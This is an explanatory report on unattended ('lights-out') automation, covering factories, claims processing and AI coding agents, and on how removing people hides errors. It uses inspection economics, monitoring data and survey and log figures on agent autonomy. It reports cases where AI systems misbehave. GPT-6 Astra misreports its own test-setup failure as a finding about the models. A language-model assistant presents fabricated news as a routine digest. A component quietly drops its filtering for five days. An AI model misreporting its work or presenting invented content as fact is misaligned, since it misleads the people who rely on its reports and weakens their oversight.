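# Lights-out automation in industry and business: throughput and the visibility of errors

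## What lights-out operation is and why errors can go unseen

Lights-out operation means running a process with no person watching or approving individual items, either for a set period or for a defined class of cases. A machine shop that cuts parts overnight with nobody on the floor works this way. So does an insurer whose software approves an application that no employee opens, or a software company that releases a code change nobody has read. The name comes from factories, where a building without people needs no lighting or, as the British engineering research organisation TWI points out, heating or air-conditioning for comfort.

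Companies adopt lights-out operation mainly to raise throughput, the number of items a process completes per unit of time, and to save labour, which TWI puts at 30% to 60% of a typical product's manufacturing cost. But the workers it removes also found errors, often without being assigned to do so. Throughput can therefore rise while error visibility falls. Error visibility is the share of its errors that an operator learns of, and how soon.

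### From machine shops to software

According to TWI, factories at first loaded their machines at the end of the day shift and let them run until the work was finished, then later added automatic feeding so that the machines could keep going. *The practical approach to an unmanned FMS operation* (Kobayashi and Inaba, 1982) describes a plant at Fujitsu Fanuc, the Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls now called FANUC, where a robot and a computer-controlled machine tool worked together without an attendant. An FMS, or flexible manufacturing system, is a group of machine tools linked by automatic transport and controlled by one computer.

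*Programmable Automation Technologies*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, quotes an observer of an automated plant in Augsburg where 28 machine tools made the centre section of the Tornado fighter. The observer reported that the system needed 52.6% fewer personnel than stand-alone machines and cut the lead time for an aircraft from about 30 months to 18. The observer gives the same 52.6% figure for machines, personnel and production time, which is a reason for some caution. Singh (2026) recounts in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* that high cost and immature sensors nevertheless held lights-out operation back for decades.

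Computer operators adopted the phrase for machine rooms that start, run and shut down with little direct contact. According to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, administrators have long managed hundreds or thousands of servers from their desks, and someone needs to enter the machine room only when hardware needs changing. Data-centre managers disagree on what "lights-out" covers. Some mean a site that runs all year with no staff on the premises, while others mean one that runs unattended overnight or at weekends, according to TechTarget's *The road to automation*. The definition above includes a "stated period" because an auditor learns very little from the label without one.

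The office equivalent of lights-out operation is straight-through processing. In securities trading, this means carrying a deal electronically from execution to settlement without manual intervention. Standard Chartered (2020) dates the industry's interest to the 1980s, while Chorafas, a writer on banking technology, says more general interest began around 1997. Swift, the interbank messaging network, claims to have invented the term, but Chorafas finds no clear evidence for this. The motive was again throughput. Euromoney's *STP runs into the red queen effect* recalls that trading volumes had exploded and US markets were under pressure to settle trades within a day.

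A natural measure of lights-out operation is the straight-through rate, the share of cases completed without human handling. A case that the software passes to a person instead of completing is called an exception. The straight-through rate does not measure correctness, so a trade settled for the wrong amount counts the same as one settled for the right amount if nobody handled either.

By January 2026 the phrase had reached programming. Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, summarised a scale of AI-assisted programming by the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro, which has six levels, numbered from zero. Werdmuller, in a post also titled *The Five Levels*, quotes Shapiro as saying that he has seen dozens of companies move through the same levels and that he modelled the scale on the US government's levels of driving automation.

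| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes code, accepting or pasting in suggested snippets |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant snippets and reviews all of them |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs in a pair with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time, while AI generates most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, while AI agents do the work |
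| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies a specification and receives software |

The important change for this report comes after level 3, when reading the code stops being the person's main job. At level 5 nobody reads the code, and Willison met one small team, later identified as StrongDM's, that already worked this way. The scale is informal. Zhenhan Chen and colleagues have since published a six-level taxonomy in *Applied Sciences*. According to the University of Gothenburg blog post *Levels of automated code development*, they argue that software engineers still lack a shared language for how much work they delegate.

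### Who is still in the building

Shapiro took the word "dark" from FANUC and described the company's factory as a place where people are "neither needed nor welcome". FANUC's plants have never fully matched that description. In the early 1980s, 19 workers tended 29 machining centres by day at its factory near Mt. Fuji. At night the machining floor was empty and one worker monitored the operation from a control room. This counts as lights-out operation because the night worker watched the plant and did not approve individual parts. But *Programmable Automation Technologies* adds that FANUC had not automated assembly or inspection, so people still had to assemble and inspect the parts machined at night before they left the factory.

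Four decades later, FANUC's machining runs unattended for long hours, including nights and weekends, according to the company's *Introduction of Factories*. People still work in other halls, where they assemble spindles and heavy parts beside collaborative robots, which are built to share a workspace with people. When FANUC moved its machining into one new factory in June 2024, it also automated some of the set-up, including the supply of cutting fluid and the exchange of the jaws that grip a part in a lathe.

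The sheet-metal factory is more instructive because FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes its early troubles. It opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation and had persistent small stoppages. Later buildings had better layouts, robot vision and extra inspections. Since renewing the first building in 2022, FANUC has aimed to run the factory for long hours "with minimal staff" rather than none. The trade magazine Industrial Automation India reports that FANUC's lines run unattended for up to 30 days, but that people still do preventive maintenance, programming and supervision.

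*探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a September 2026 report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a visit at ten at night to a Shenyang Machine Tool workshop where almost nobody was present. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms gripped and clamped them. Previously, one worker looked after one or two machines at most, loading and unloading them by hand. A workshop manager told the reporters that productivity had risen by 50%, but the report gives no figure for defects. The workshop's AI system monitors for people smoking, which suggests that the place is less empty than it looks at night.

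The same reporters visited an ore-processing plant belonging to the steelmaker Ansteel, where inspection robots patrol between two large ball mills. The company has moved its staff to a control centre two kilometres away. They run the whole process from there, and their screens show only what the sensors send.

Maintenance still requires people nearby, even where loading no longer does. Singh writes that many plants have software that mirrors the state of their equipment, but much of it only displays readings and cannot act on a machine. A person therefore has to monitor the readings.

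### Loud and silent failures

Some failures stop the process or set off an alarm. In early flexible manufacturing systems, the carts often had only one path between two points, so a single stuck cart could halt the whole system. A failure like this can lose a night's production, but it is easy to notice, and the line makes no bad parts while it is stopped.

A silent failure is a wrong result that triggers no alarm and looks like a normal one. Singh mentions a fixture, which holds a part in place, that drifts out of tolerance. The machine keeps cutting with the same cycle time, but the parts come out slightly wrong. If such a part passes every later check and reaches a customer or the next process, it is an escaped error.

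Software that writes prose or code can fail unnoticed because its faulty output can look convincing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that was built on language models and ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page among the material for the system's news digest. The language model treated the error text as news and wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. (Hugging Face hosts AI models.) The user received the analysis as a routine update, and every automated test was still passing. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

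It is hard to say how common such failures are. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures, in which code passed its tests but was insecure, in 1,030 runs of AI coding systems. That is about one in six, but the tasks came from two collections that focus on security, so the same rate should not be assumed for everyday programming.

A steady quality score does not rule out a silent failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites work by Pandey on AI agents in production, where measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive periods while the diversity of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

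### What the person supplied besides labour

A person working in a process can notice things that nobody asked them to look for. A machinist might hear that a cut sounds different, or a claims clerk might see the same bank account twice in one afternoon. An automated check tests only for faults that somebody has already imagined. TWI suspects that so few factories have reached the goal of running unmanned because people may still be the best way of dealing with problems as they arise.

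The system in Wu's incidents had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 further checks on its configuration and rules. Yet people found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output and noticing that something was wrong. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the rule checks had prevented none of them, though extended versions of the checks could block 87% from recurring.

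These figures somewhat overstate people's advantage over automated checks, because Wu included only incidents in which the automated indicators had stayed green for a time, leaving out faults that the tests caught promptly. The study also covers only one system with one human operator. Even so, a large set of checks missed 22 real failures, and looking at the product revealed most of them.

By correcting mistakes, the person also provided evidence of how common they were. Suppose software drafts 1,000 decisions a month and a clerk corrects 30 before they go out. The organisation then knows that the software is wrong at least 3% of the time. If the clerk catches three in four errors, the software actually makes 40, an error rate of 4%, and ten go out uncorrected. If the organisation removes the clerk, all 40 go out, recorded corrections drop to zero, and the straight-through rate rises to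 100%. Every number the manager sees improves, but the organisation has lost its only source of information about the error rate.

### Throughput, error rate and detection delay

The damage from a silent failure depends largely on how many bad items go out before anyone finds it. For a fault that produces errors at a steady rate, the relation is simple:

errors released before discovery = throughput × error rate × detection delay

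Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. If a process completes 1,000 items an hour, a fault spoils 1% of them, and no one discovers it for 8 hours, the process releases 1,000 × 0.01 × 8 = 80 bad items. At ten times the throughput and the same error rate, it releases 800. To keep the total at 80, someone would have to discover the fault within 48 minutes.

In practice, errors can go undetected for far longer than a shift. The failures in Wu's study went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, which would mean between 130 and 14,400 bad items in the 1,000-an-hour process. High volume also multiplies the effect of small faults. ZURB's *Intercom's Fin scores thousands of test chats pass/fail* reports that Intercom, which sells an AI agent for customer service, has said that a 1% regression at its scale affects thousands of conversations a day.

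The three quantities are not independent. A broken tool that spoils every part does a lot of damage per hour, but anyone who checks a few parts the next morning will see it. A fault that spoils 1% of parts is much easier to miss, because a person who examines 20 parts has only about an 18% chance of finding a bad one. So the low error rate that makes a process look fit to run alone also tends to lengthen the delay before anyone notices a fault.

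An operator can also count the delay in items instead of time, which removes throughput from the calculation. If someone measures every 500th part, a fault that spoils every part can let at most 499 bad ones through before a measurement, however fast the line runs. But a faster line needs more frequent measurements.

The case for removing people is strongest at high volume. Looking at each of 1,000 items for ten seconds takes about 2.8 hours, so checking 1,000 items an hour requires three people doing nothing else. Checking 10,000 an hour requires 28 people. Items also have to wait to be checked. People introduce errors too. *Programmable Automation Technologies* notes that a machinist guiding a tool by hand will probably follow a slightly different procedure for each part, whereas a machine under program control repeats the same one. If the program is wrong, every part is wrong in the same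 way, but this consistency makes the cause easier to trace.

Automation can also make errors easier to find because it records details that people don't write down, such as the angle of every bend in a sheet of metal. FANUC's third sheet-metal building, which opened in 2016, inspects bending angles and monitors welds, and the company says this has made quality more stable. FANUC also says that equipment that detects changes in accuracy has reduced defects in its machining factories, though it publishes no figures. With such records, an operator may learn within minutes of a fault that a night watchman would never have seen.

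A record shortens the delay only if a person or a program acts on it. One component in Wu's system could not find a file it needed, so it switched to an unfiltered mode and logged the change. Nobody read the log entry, and the component ran unfiltered for five days.

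## Deciding which work can run without people

It is useful to decide whether a single class of work, such as brackets of one design or windscreen claims under $500, can run unattended. An operator rarely has to decide this for a whole factory or claims department. An error rate for the whole department mixes easy cases with hard ones. Software that gets 98% of all claims right may get only 80% of claims involving three vehicles right.

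For each class, the operator needs answers to five questions:

- How often does the process get this work wrong now, and is that rate stable?
- What does an escaped error cost?
- Can anyone undo the error, and for how long?
- How soon does the outcome show whether the item was right?
- How well do people do the same work?

A short record of good results is weak evidence of reliability. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, applies Laplace's rule of succession to a factory that receives parts in lots. If c of the first L lots were free of defects, the probability that the next lot will be free of defects is (c + 1) / (L + 2). This is 1/2 before any lot has arrived, 2/3 after one clean lot and 99.9% after 1,000 clean lots. The calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the supplier and holds only while the supplier's process stays the same.

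The cost of an escaped error is usually the hardest figure to get. According to Michel Baudin's blog, damage to the company's reputation makes up most of it, and the cost rises the further a defect travels. A bad part found at assembly disrupts the line. One found at final test may force workers to take the product apart, and one that reaches a customer may injure them.

Whether an error is reversible depends partly on when someone notices it. If a bank can recall a payment only within two days, it can't recall a wrong payment that it discovers after a month. Errors show up sooner in some kinds of work than in others. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) contrasts coding agents with agents that handle insurance approvals. (An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps.) A compiler and a set of tests can check a coding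 agent's output within minutes, while the insurance teams learn of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

An operator should compare software's error rate with that of the people now doing the work, because demanding zero errors from software means keeping whatever errors people make. If clerks misfile 4% of letters and software misfiles 3%, the software makes fewer errors. The operator should also compare software alone with software plus a reviewer, because a reviewer might bring the 3% down to 1%. Many organisations cannot make either comparison. Only 39% of the practitioners Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

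### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, whose teaching helped transform Japanese manufacturing after 1950, turned two of these answers into a rule in his book *Out of the Crisis*. He considered a factory that receives some bad parts and must decide whether to test parts before assembly. He found that the cheapest policy is to test either every part or none.

The derivation is short. Let p be the share of bad items, k₁ the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the cost of letting one bad item through. Inspecting everything costs k₁ per item. Inspecting nothing costs p × k₂ per item on average. (The factory also has to replace each bad part, but it pays for that under both policies, so the cost cancels out.) Inspection is therefore worth its price when

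p > k₁ / k₂

Inspecting a fraction f of the items costs f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂ per item. This cost is linear in f, so it is lowest at f = 0 or f = 1. Inspecting half the items costs the average of inspecting none and inspecting all.

*Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), by SPC for Excel, reproduces two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested all 60 in each television, wasting almost $18 per set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking broke even at an error rate of 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, high enough to justify checking every transaction.

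The same arithmetic applies to office work. Suppose a person can review an automated decision for $4, and a wrong decision that gets out costs $200. The break-even error rate is 4 / 200 = 2%. For a process that handles 10,000 items a day:

| Error rate | Cost per item with review | Cost per item without review | Daily effect of dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | $2 | Saves $20,000 |
| 2% | $4 | $4 | None |
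| 5% | $4 | $10 | Loses $60,000 |

At a 1% error rate, the case for removing the reviewers is strong. They cost twice as much as the errors they prevent, and the operator could spend the $20,000 a day on improving the process. The table also favors keeping the reviewers, because it assumes that they catch every error. If they catch three in four, the break-even rate rises to 4 / (0.75 × 200), or about 2.7%.

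### Why the rule needs a stable error rate

If the error rate drifts from 1% to 5%, each unreviewed item costs $6 more than a reviewed one. Each day the drift goes unnoticed cancels three days of earlier savings, and a month of it costs $1.8 million. An operator who follows the rule and inspects nothing no longer knows the error rate that justified the decision.

In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming argued that a manufacturer can predict tomorrow's quality only if the process is in statistical control, with results that vary randomly around a steady level. Without that, the manufacturer "can make no rational prediction" about product or costs. Deming added that manufacturing processes do not reach this state naturally, so workers have to find and remove the causes of unusual variation one at a time. The paper also mentions a company that reduced its recorded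 defects by eliminating eight of its ten inspectors, which Deming called successful until the defective goods started coming back with claims.

For the same reason, SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means checking enough material to know the supplier's process is in control. This is consistent with the all-or-none proof, which covers only a check's effect on the item being checked. A check also gives information about the items nobody looks at. Reviewing 100 of the 10,000 daily decisions would provide that information for $400, a fiftieth of the saving, if the operator picks them at random as holdouts. Holdouts are cases that qualified for automatic handling but get a full examination anyway.

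Deming's rule also assumes that a later test will catch any defects. The television maker tests every finished set, and a set with a bad circuit fails. So even if nobody inspects incoming circuits, the company finds every bad one later and can count them. A claims department that pays out automatically may have no such final test, and without one it lacks the feedback that made "inspect nothing" reasonably safe for the television maker.

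Some work never qualifies to run without people. Papadakis, a specialist in industrial quality and inspection, compared the rule with several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several cases this had not happened after a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Deming regarded dependence on inspection as "hazardous and costly", but according to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* he accepted that extreme cases, such as when safety is at stake, may require inspecting everything.

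Michel Baudin's blog recommends full inspection for new items and for suppliers the factory does not yet trust. A new version of an AI model should get the same full inspection, even if it scores better on benchmarks. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent.

### Tesla's retreat in 2018

Tesla's experience with the Model 3 shows that it can be risky to automate work that is still changing. Tesla had planned to build 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of 2017, on unusually automated lines, but it built only 2,425 in the whole last quarter of that year. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told CBS News that Tesla had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that had not worked. On Twitter, he said that the excessive automation was his mistake and that humans were underrated.

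One robot was meant to lay fibreglass mats on the battery pack but could not reliably pick up the fluffy material. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise and stopped fitting them, Musk told investors that May. The company had spent months automating an unnecessary step. It would also have had to pay a worker to lay the mats by hand, but it could have moved that worker to another job the next day.

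Tesla put people back on parts of the line, opened another assembly line in a large tent and built 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of June 2018. Because it changed so much at once, nobody can say how much of the recovery came from using less automation. Tesla also had the advantage that its failures were easy to see, because they reduced the number of finished cars. An insurer that automated an equally unsettled process could have met its volume target every week while sending out wrong decisions.

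Heavy automation can still work once a process has matured, as it did in the sheet-metal buildings FANUC opened after its troubled first one.

### How far organisations let AI agents run

In the data available so far, most organisations that use AI agents still keep people closely involved. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025, analysed answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the output in 74% of systems, although only 31 respondents answered that question.

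The interviews help explain how unreliable software gets into production. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes cannot reach real systems. Another team's agent diagnoses faults and writes bug reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. Several teams started with their own employees as users, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were nearby. All these measures limit the harm from errors or make them reversible but don't reduce the error rate, which is sensible when nobody can measure that rate well.

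Respondents' main motive for using agents was productivity, which 80% named, while 12% named reducing risk. Interviewed teams reported that agents that took minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people. Many of these systems kept a human reviewer, which weakens the argument that an operator must remove the reviewer to gain throughput. A reviewer limits throughput only once the agent produces work faster than the reviewer can check it.

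The participants were volunteers, many from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Usage logs avoid some of this bias. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed such logs in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message), 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also could not see reviews that customers carried out later in their own systems.

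Anthropic has a fuller view of Claude Code, its programming agent:

| Measure | Earlier period or newer users | Later period or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest 0.1% of runs | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Runs that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

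The median run lasted only about 45 seconds. Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, and the logs don't record how many errors users missed. In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

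A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Based on the five questions, one would expect the reverse. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may both take on harder tasks and grant more freedom. So people may be withdrawing from complex work because checking it is tedious, regardless of how often it contains errors.

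Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If that holds elsewhere, many operators are supervising agents more than they now need to. However, Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its staff are unusually skilled at using it. Models have also improved a lot since Anthropic collected these data, so agents probably run alone more often now. An operator still needs to know how well agents do the particular work it wants to automate.

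### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research organisation Epoch AI tested which of its own work could run without people by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Staff graded the results against the rubric they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. In the first round, published in October, the two leading models averaged 65%.

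A score of 65% means that the average output met 65% of the requirements, not that 65% of the outputs were usable. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output had a person submitted it, so in Deming's terms p was close to 100%. The missing requirements may also be the hard ones. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the text limit for the models it was testing too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

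*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the second round, published on November 17. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. An operator who relied on the index alone could have given models tasks whose results Epoch would have sent back. Hong and colleagues report that in the first round, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

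The test covers one small organisation with demanding standards, so its scores are weak evidence about routine paperwork. In a broader measure, the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. It still fell short on most projects, but the sixfold rise means that a list of tasks that can run without people goes out of date quickly.

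Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The task is a good candidate for automation even though some first attempts fail, since a person can spot most bad charts at a glance and ask for another.

### Three tasks classified

Suppose an insurer wants to know which of three tasks its software can do without review. The figures here are invented.

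| | Sorting incoming e-mail | Paying windscreen claims under $500 | Refusing cover for surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 3%, steady for a year | 1%, steady for three months | 0.5%, from 400 checked cases |
| People's error rate | 4% | 1.5% | Unknown |
| Cost of one review | $0.50 | $4 | $40 |
| Cost of an escaped error | $5 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Break-even error rate | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
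| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by forwarding the message | Partly | Often not |
| When does the outcome show? | Within a day | In weeks for underpayments, perhaps never for overpayments | After months, or never |

The e-mail can run unattended. Its error rate is the highest of the three but well below break-even, and a department that receives a message by mistake will notice and forward it, which serves the same purpose as Deming's final test.

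Windscreen claims can also run without routine review, with conditions. The error rate is half the break-even rate, which leaves a little room for drift. Customers will probably complain about underpayments but not overpayments, so the insurer has to look for overpayments itself, using random holdouts. The $500 limit caps the loss from any one claim. Routine review resumes if the estimated error rate approaches 2% or the supplier changes the model.

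Refusals of surgery should stay with a person. The observed error rate of 0.5% is above the break-even rate, because errors would cost an average of $100 per unreviewed refusal, while a review costs $40. But that rate comes from two errors in 400 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the cost comparison alone cannot settle the matter. The other answers favor keeping a person involved, because a patient may go without treatment long before anyone discovers the mistake.

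Surgery approvals belong in a separate class. A wrong approval costs the insurer the price of the operation, perhaps $8,000, so the break-even rate is 0.5%. No patient goes untreated while the mistake goes unnoticed.

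## Making the process stop when something goes wrong

The $500 limit on windscreen claims caps the loss from one wrong payment, but not the total loss if a fault makes the software pay every claim twice. To limit that loss, the process has to stop itself. The best-known example is a power loom that Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, developed in 1896. It stopped when a crosswise thread broke. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* describes a loom that also stopped when a lengthwise thread broke. One worker could then run several looms instead of constantly watching one, and the cloth had fewer flaws.

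Toyota calls the principle *jidoka*, loosely "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects an abnormality stops automatically, and a worker who notices one can stop the line by pulling a cord. In both cases a display board called the *andon* lights up to call someone. Toyota gives two reasons for working this way. Defective products do not leave the process, and nobody has to watch a machine that is running well, which makes jidoka partly an argument for removing people.

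Stopping the process sacrifices output to make a fault impossible to ignore. It cuts the detection delay to about one item for any fault the machine can detect, and the lost output gives people an immediate reason to find the cause. A log entry does neither, as when the component in Wu's system ran unfiltered for five days. Modern Machine Shop's *Merging Advances* credits part of the recent spread of lights-out machining to software that charts when each machine is idle, because unexpected gaps show a shop which problems to fix first.

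Toyota advises doing the work by hand first to learn what goes wrong and so which abnormalities a machine should detect. A stop at night in an empty building can last until morning, while during the day a worker who sees the andon signal may clear the same fault in minutes.

### What each check in a machining cell misses

In an automated cell, a robot might load metal blanks into a computer-controlled machine that drills and mills them overnight. Before cutting, the machine finds each blank's exact position by touching it with a probe, a stylus that sends a signal on contact. This detects a badly loaded blank but doesn't check the cutting tools.

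The cheapest protection against worn tools is a counter in the machine's control. Tate (2025), in *Keep The Machine Doors Closed*, describes a robot-loaded cell whose roughing and finishing tools lasted only 100 parts, and where the shop could lose four to eight hours of production to a tool change. The shop loaded eight of each tool, enough for 800 parts, and set the control to move to the next pair after every 100. However, the counter only tracks how many parts a tool has been used on, so a tool that breaks on its third part stays in service for another 97.

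A shop can find broken tools by checking them between cuts. A whisker sensor swings a small wire towards the tool, and if the wire travels too far, the tool is missing or broken. It misses a chipped tip if the wire touches the tool higher up. A tool setter measures the tool's length and can detect a chipped drill point. A laser tool setter can measure a delicate tool while it spins, without touching it. If a tool breaks during a cut, none of these checks can detect it until the cut is over, and the tool may have ruined the part by then.

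Load monitoring tracks how much power the spindle draws during the cut. The power rises as a tool becomes dull and may drop when a broken tool no longer touches the metal. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Tool Condition Monitoring* (Kelly and O'Donnell, 2007) lists several ways to set the limits. The simplest is one fixed maximum for the whole job. But this limit has to be above the heaviest normal cut, so it can miss the failure of a small drill that draws little power. A tighter method records the load during a good cycle and allows a band around that curve. The band catches smaller faults, but a slightly harder batch of metal can also push the load outside it.

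*A Study on Tool Breakage Detection Technology* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a cheap current sensor that clips onto the motor cable. The sensor's signal showed a break in more than 18 of 20 runs, within one to three seconds. At the test's spindle speed of 20,000 revolutions a minute, the tool turns about 330 to 1,000 times in that period. The neural networks that classified the signal needed another 15 to 58 seconds. The operator simulated the breaks by removing the load or lightly striking the tool, so the result may not hold for real breaks.

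One shop owner found a way to check for broken tools without buying a sensor. In Modern Machine Shop's *A Different Approach to Tool-Break Detection*, Eric Sun describes sending a small drill into a hole that an earlier tool should have made. If the machine measures any load, metal is still in the way, so the earlier tool must have broken. Because this checks the product rather than the tool, it works however the tool failed. It does not show whether the hole is the right size.

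The machine can probe the finished part itself, which can be safer than having a person do it. In *Controlling Quality* (Russell, 2005), a production leader at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney says that an operator who typed a correction of 0.010 inches instead of 0.001 could ruin a $100,000 part. The company's machines now measure the part and enter the correction themselves.

A probe in the spindle moves on the same axes as the cutting tool. If wear makes an axis travel a few thousandths of an inch too far, the machine cuts the feature in the wrong place, then measures it with the same error, and the part appears correct. These are called correlated errors because a producer and its checker tend to make them on the same items. Probing more parts doesn't help, because every measurement contains the same error. The remedy is an independent instrument, such as a laser that maps how the axes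 really move. Pratt & Whitney requalified its machines every six months, so an axis that went wrong just after a check could distort measurements for most of that time unless another inspection revealed it.

Together these checks detect only part of what an attentive machinist notices. Experienced operators recognise a worn tool from the look of the metal chips, changes in sound and the power the motor draws, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on an EU-funded monitoring project. Load monitoring measures the power draw, and a vibration sensor picks up some of the changes in sound. Even so, IMTS, the American machine-tool trade show, reports that some cells need a person only weekly or monthly, to change tools or add material.

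### The cost of false stops

Suppose the cell makes 500 parts a night and raises a false alarm on 0.2% of good parts. That seems excellent, since it judges 998 of every 1,000 good parts correctly. But the chance of finishing the night without a false stop is 0.998 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 37%. If nobody is there to restart the machine, a false stop also costs all the parts it would have made before morning:

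| False alarms per part | Nights without a false stop | Average output, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 99 |
| 0.2% | 37% | 316 |
| 0.05% | 78% | 442 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 488 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, the cell loses more than a third of its output to false alarms. By day, with a worker who restarts the cell in five minutes, the same monitor would stop production for about five minutes per 500 parts. A cautious engineer who installs five independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, would get roughly the result in the 1% row.

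Showing that a monitor is good enough takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, an operator needs about 30,000 good parts in a row without a false alarm, or 60 full nights. Lai and colleagues had 20 samples of normal machining. A monitor that raised no false alarms on those could still have a true false-alarm rate of 14%.

False alarms give operators a strong reason to loosen the monitor's limits. If a tool breaks once in 5,000 parts, a monitor with a 0.2% false alarm rate stops the cell needlessly about ten times for every real break. The morning shift repeatedly finds the machine stopped and the tool undamaged. Someone raises the limit, and output improves the next night. The harm appears only when a tool breaks and the monitor misses it, perhaps weeks later. If the bad parts look normal, people in the shop may never notice the problem.

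Many shops went further and switched their monitors off. Kelly and O'Donnell cite several studies that found most purchased tool-monitoring systems switched off, mainly because of false alarms. In a 1999 study they cite, fewer than 40% of users were satisfied, and users also complained about missed breaks. This evidence is old, and sensors and software have improved since. Users also caused some of the trouble. Tests at one factory showed that better set-up and training would have prevented many of its false alarms. But with any monitor, a more sensitive limit catches more breaks and also raises more false alarms.

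The best limit depends on what each mistake costs. Let C be the cost of stopping and L the loss from carrying on with a broken tool. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a break is higher than C / L, which is Deming's inspection rule in another form. If a stop costs $500 in lost output and carrying on would do $1,000 of damage to iron castings, the machine should stop only when the probability of a break is above 50%. If carrying on would ruin a $100,000 aircraft engine part, the limit falls to 0.5%.

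Kelly and O'Donnell conclude that monitors should report a probability instead of a yes or no. A shop could use the same monitor for both jobs and set a different limit for each. With a yes-or-no alarm, the supplier's engineers have in effect chosen C / L without knowing what the customer makes.

### Responses short of a halt

Halting is only one possible response to an alarm, and with nobody in the building it is often the most expensive one.

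| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Risk if the fault is real |
|---|---|---|
| Set the part aside and continue | Someone inspects one good part in the morning | The next parts may be bad too |
| Change to a spare tool | Some unused tool life | If the tool was not the cause, the spare may fail as well |
| Slow down | Longer cycle times | The machine may hide a growing fault by compensating for it |
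| Switch to another job | Late delivery of the first job | A fault in the machine itself affects the new job |
| Halt | All output until someone restarts the machine | No further bad parts |

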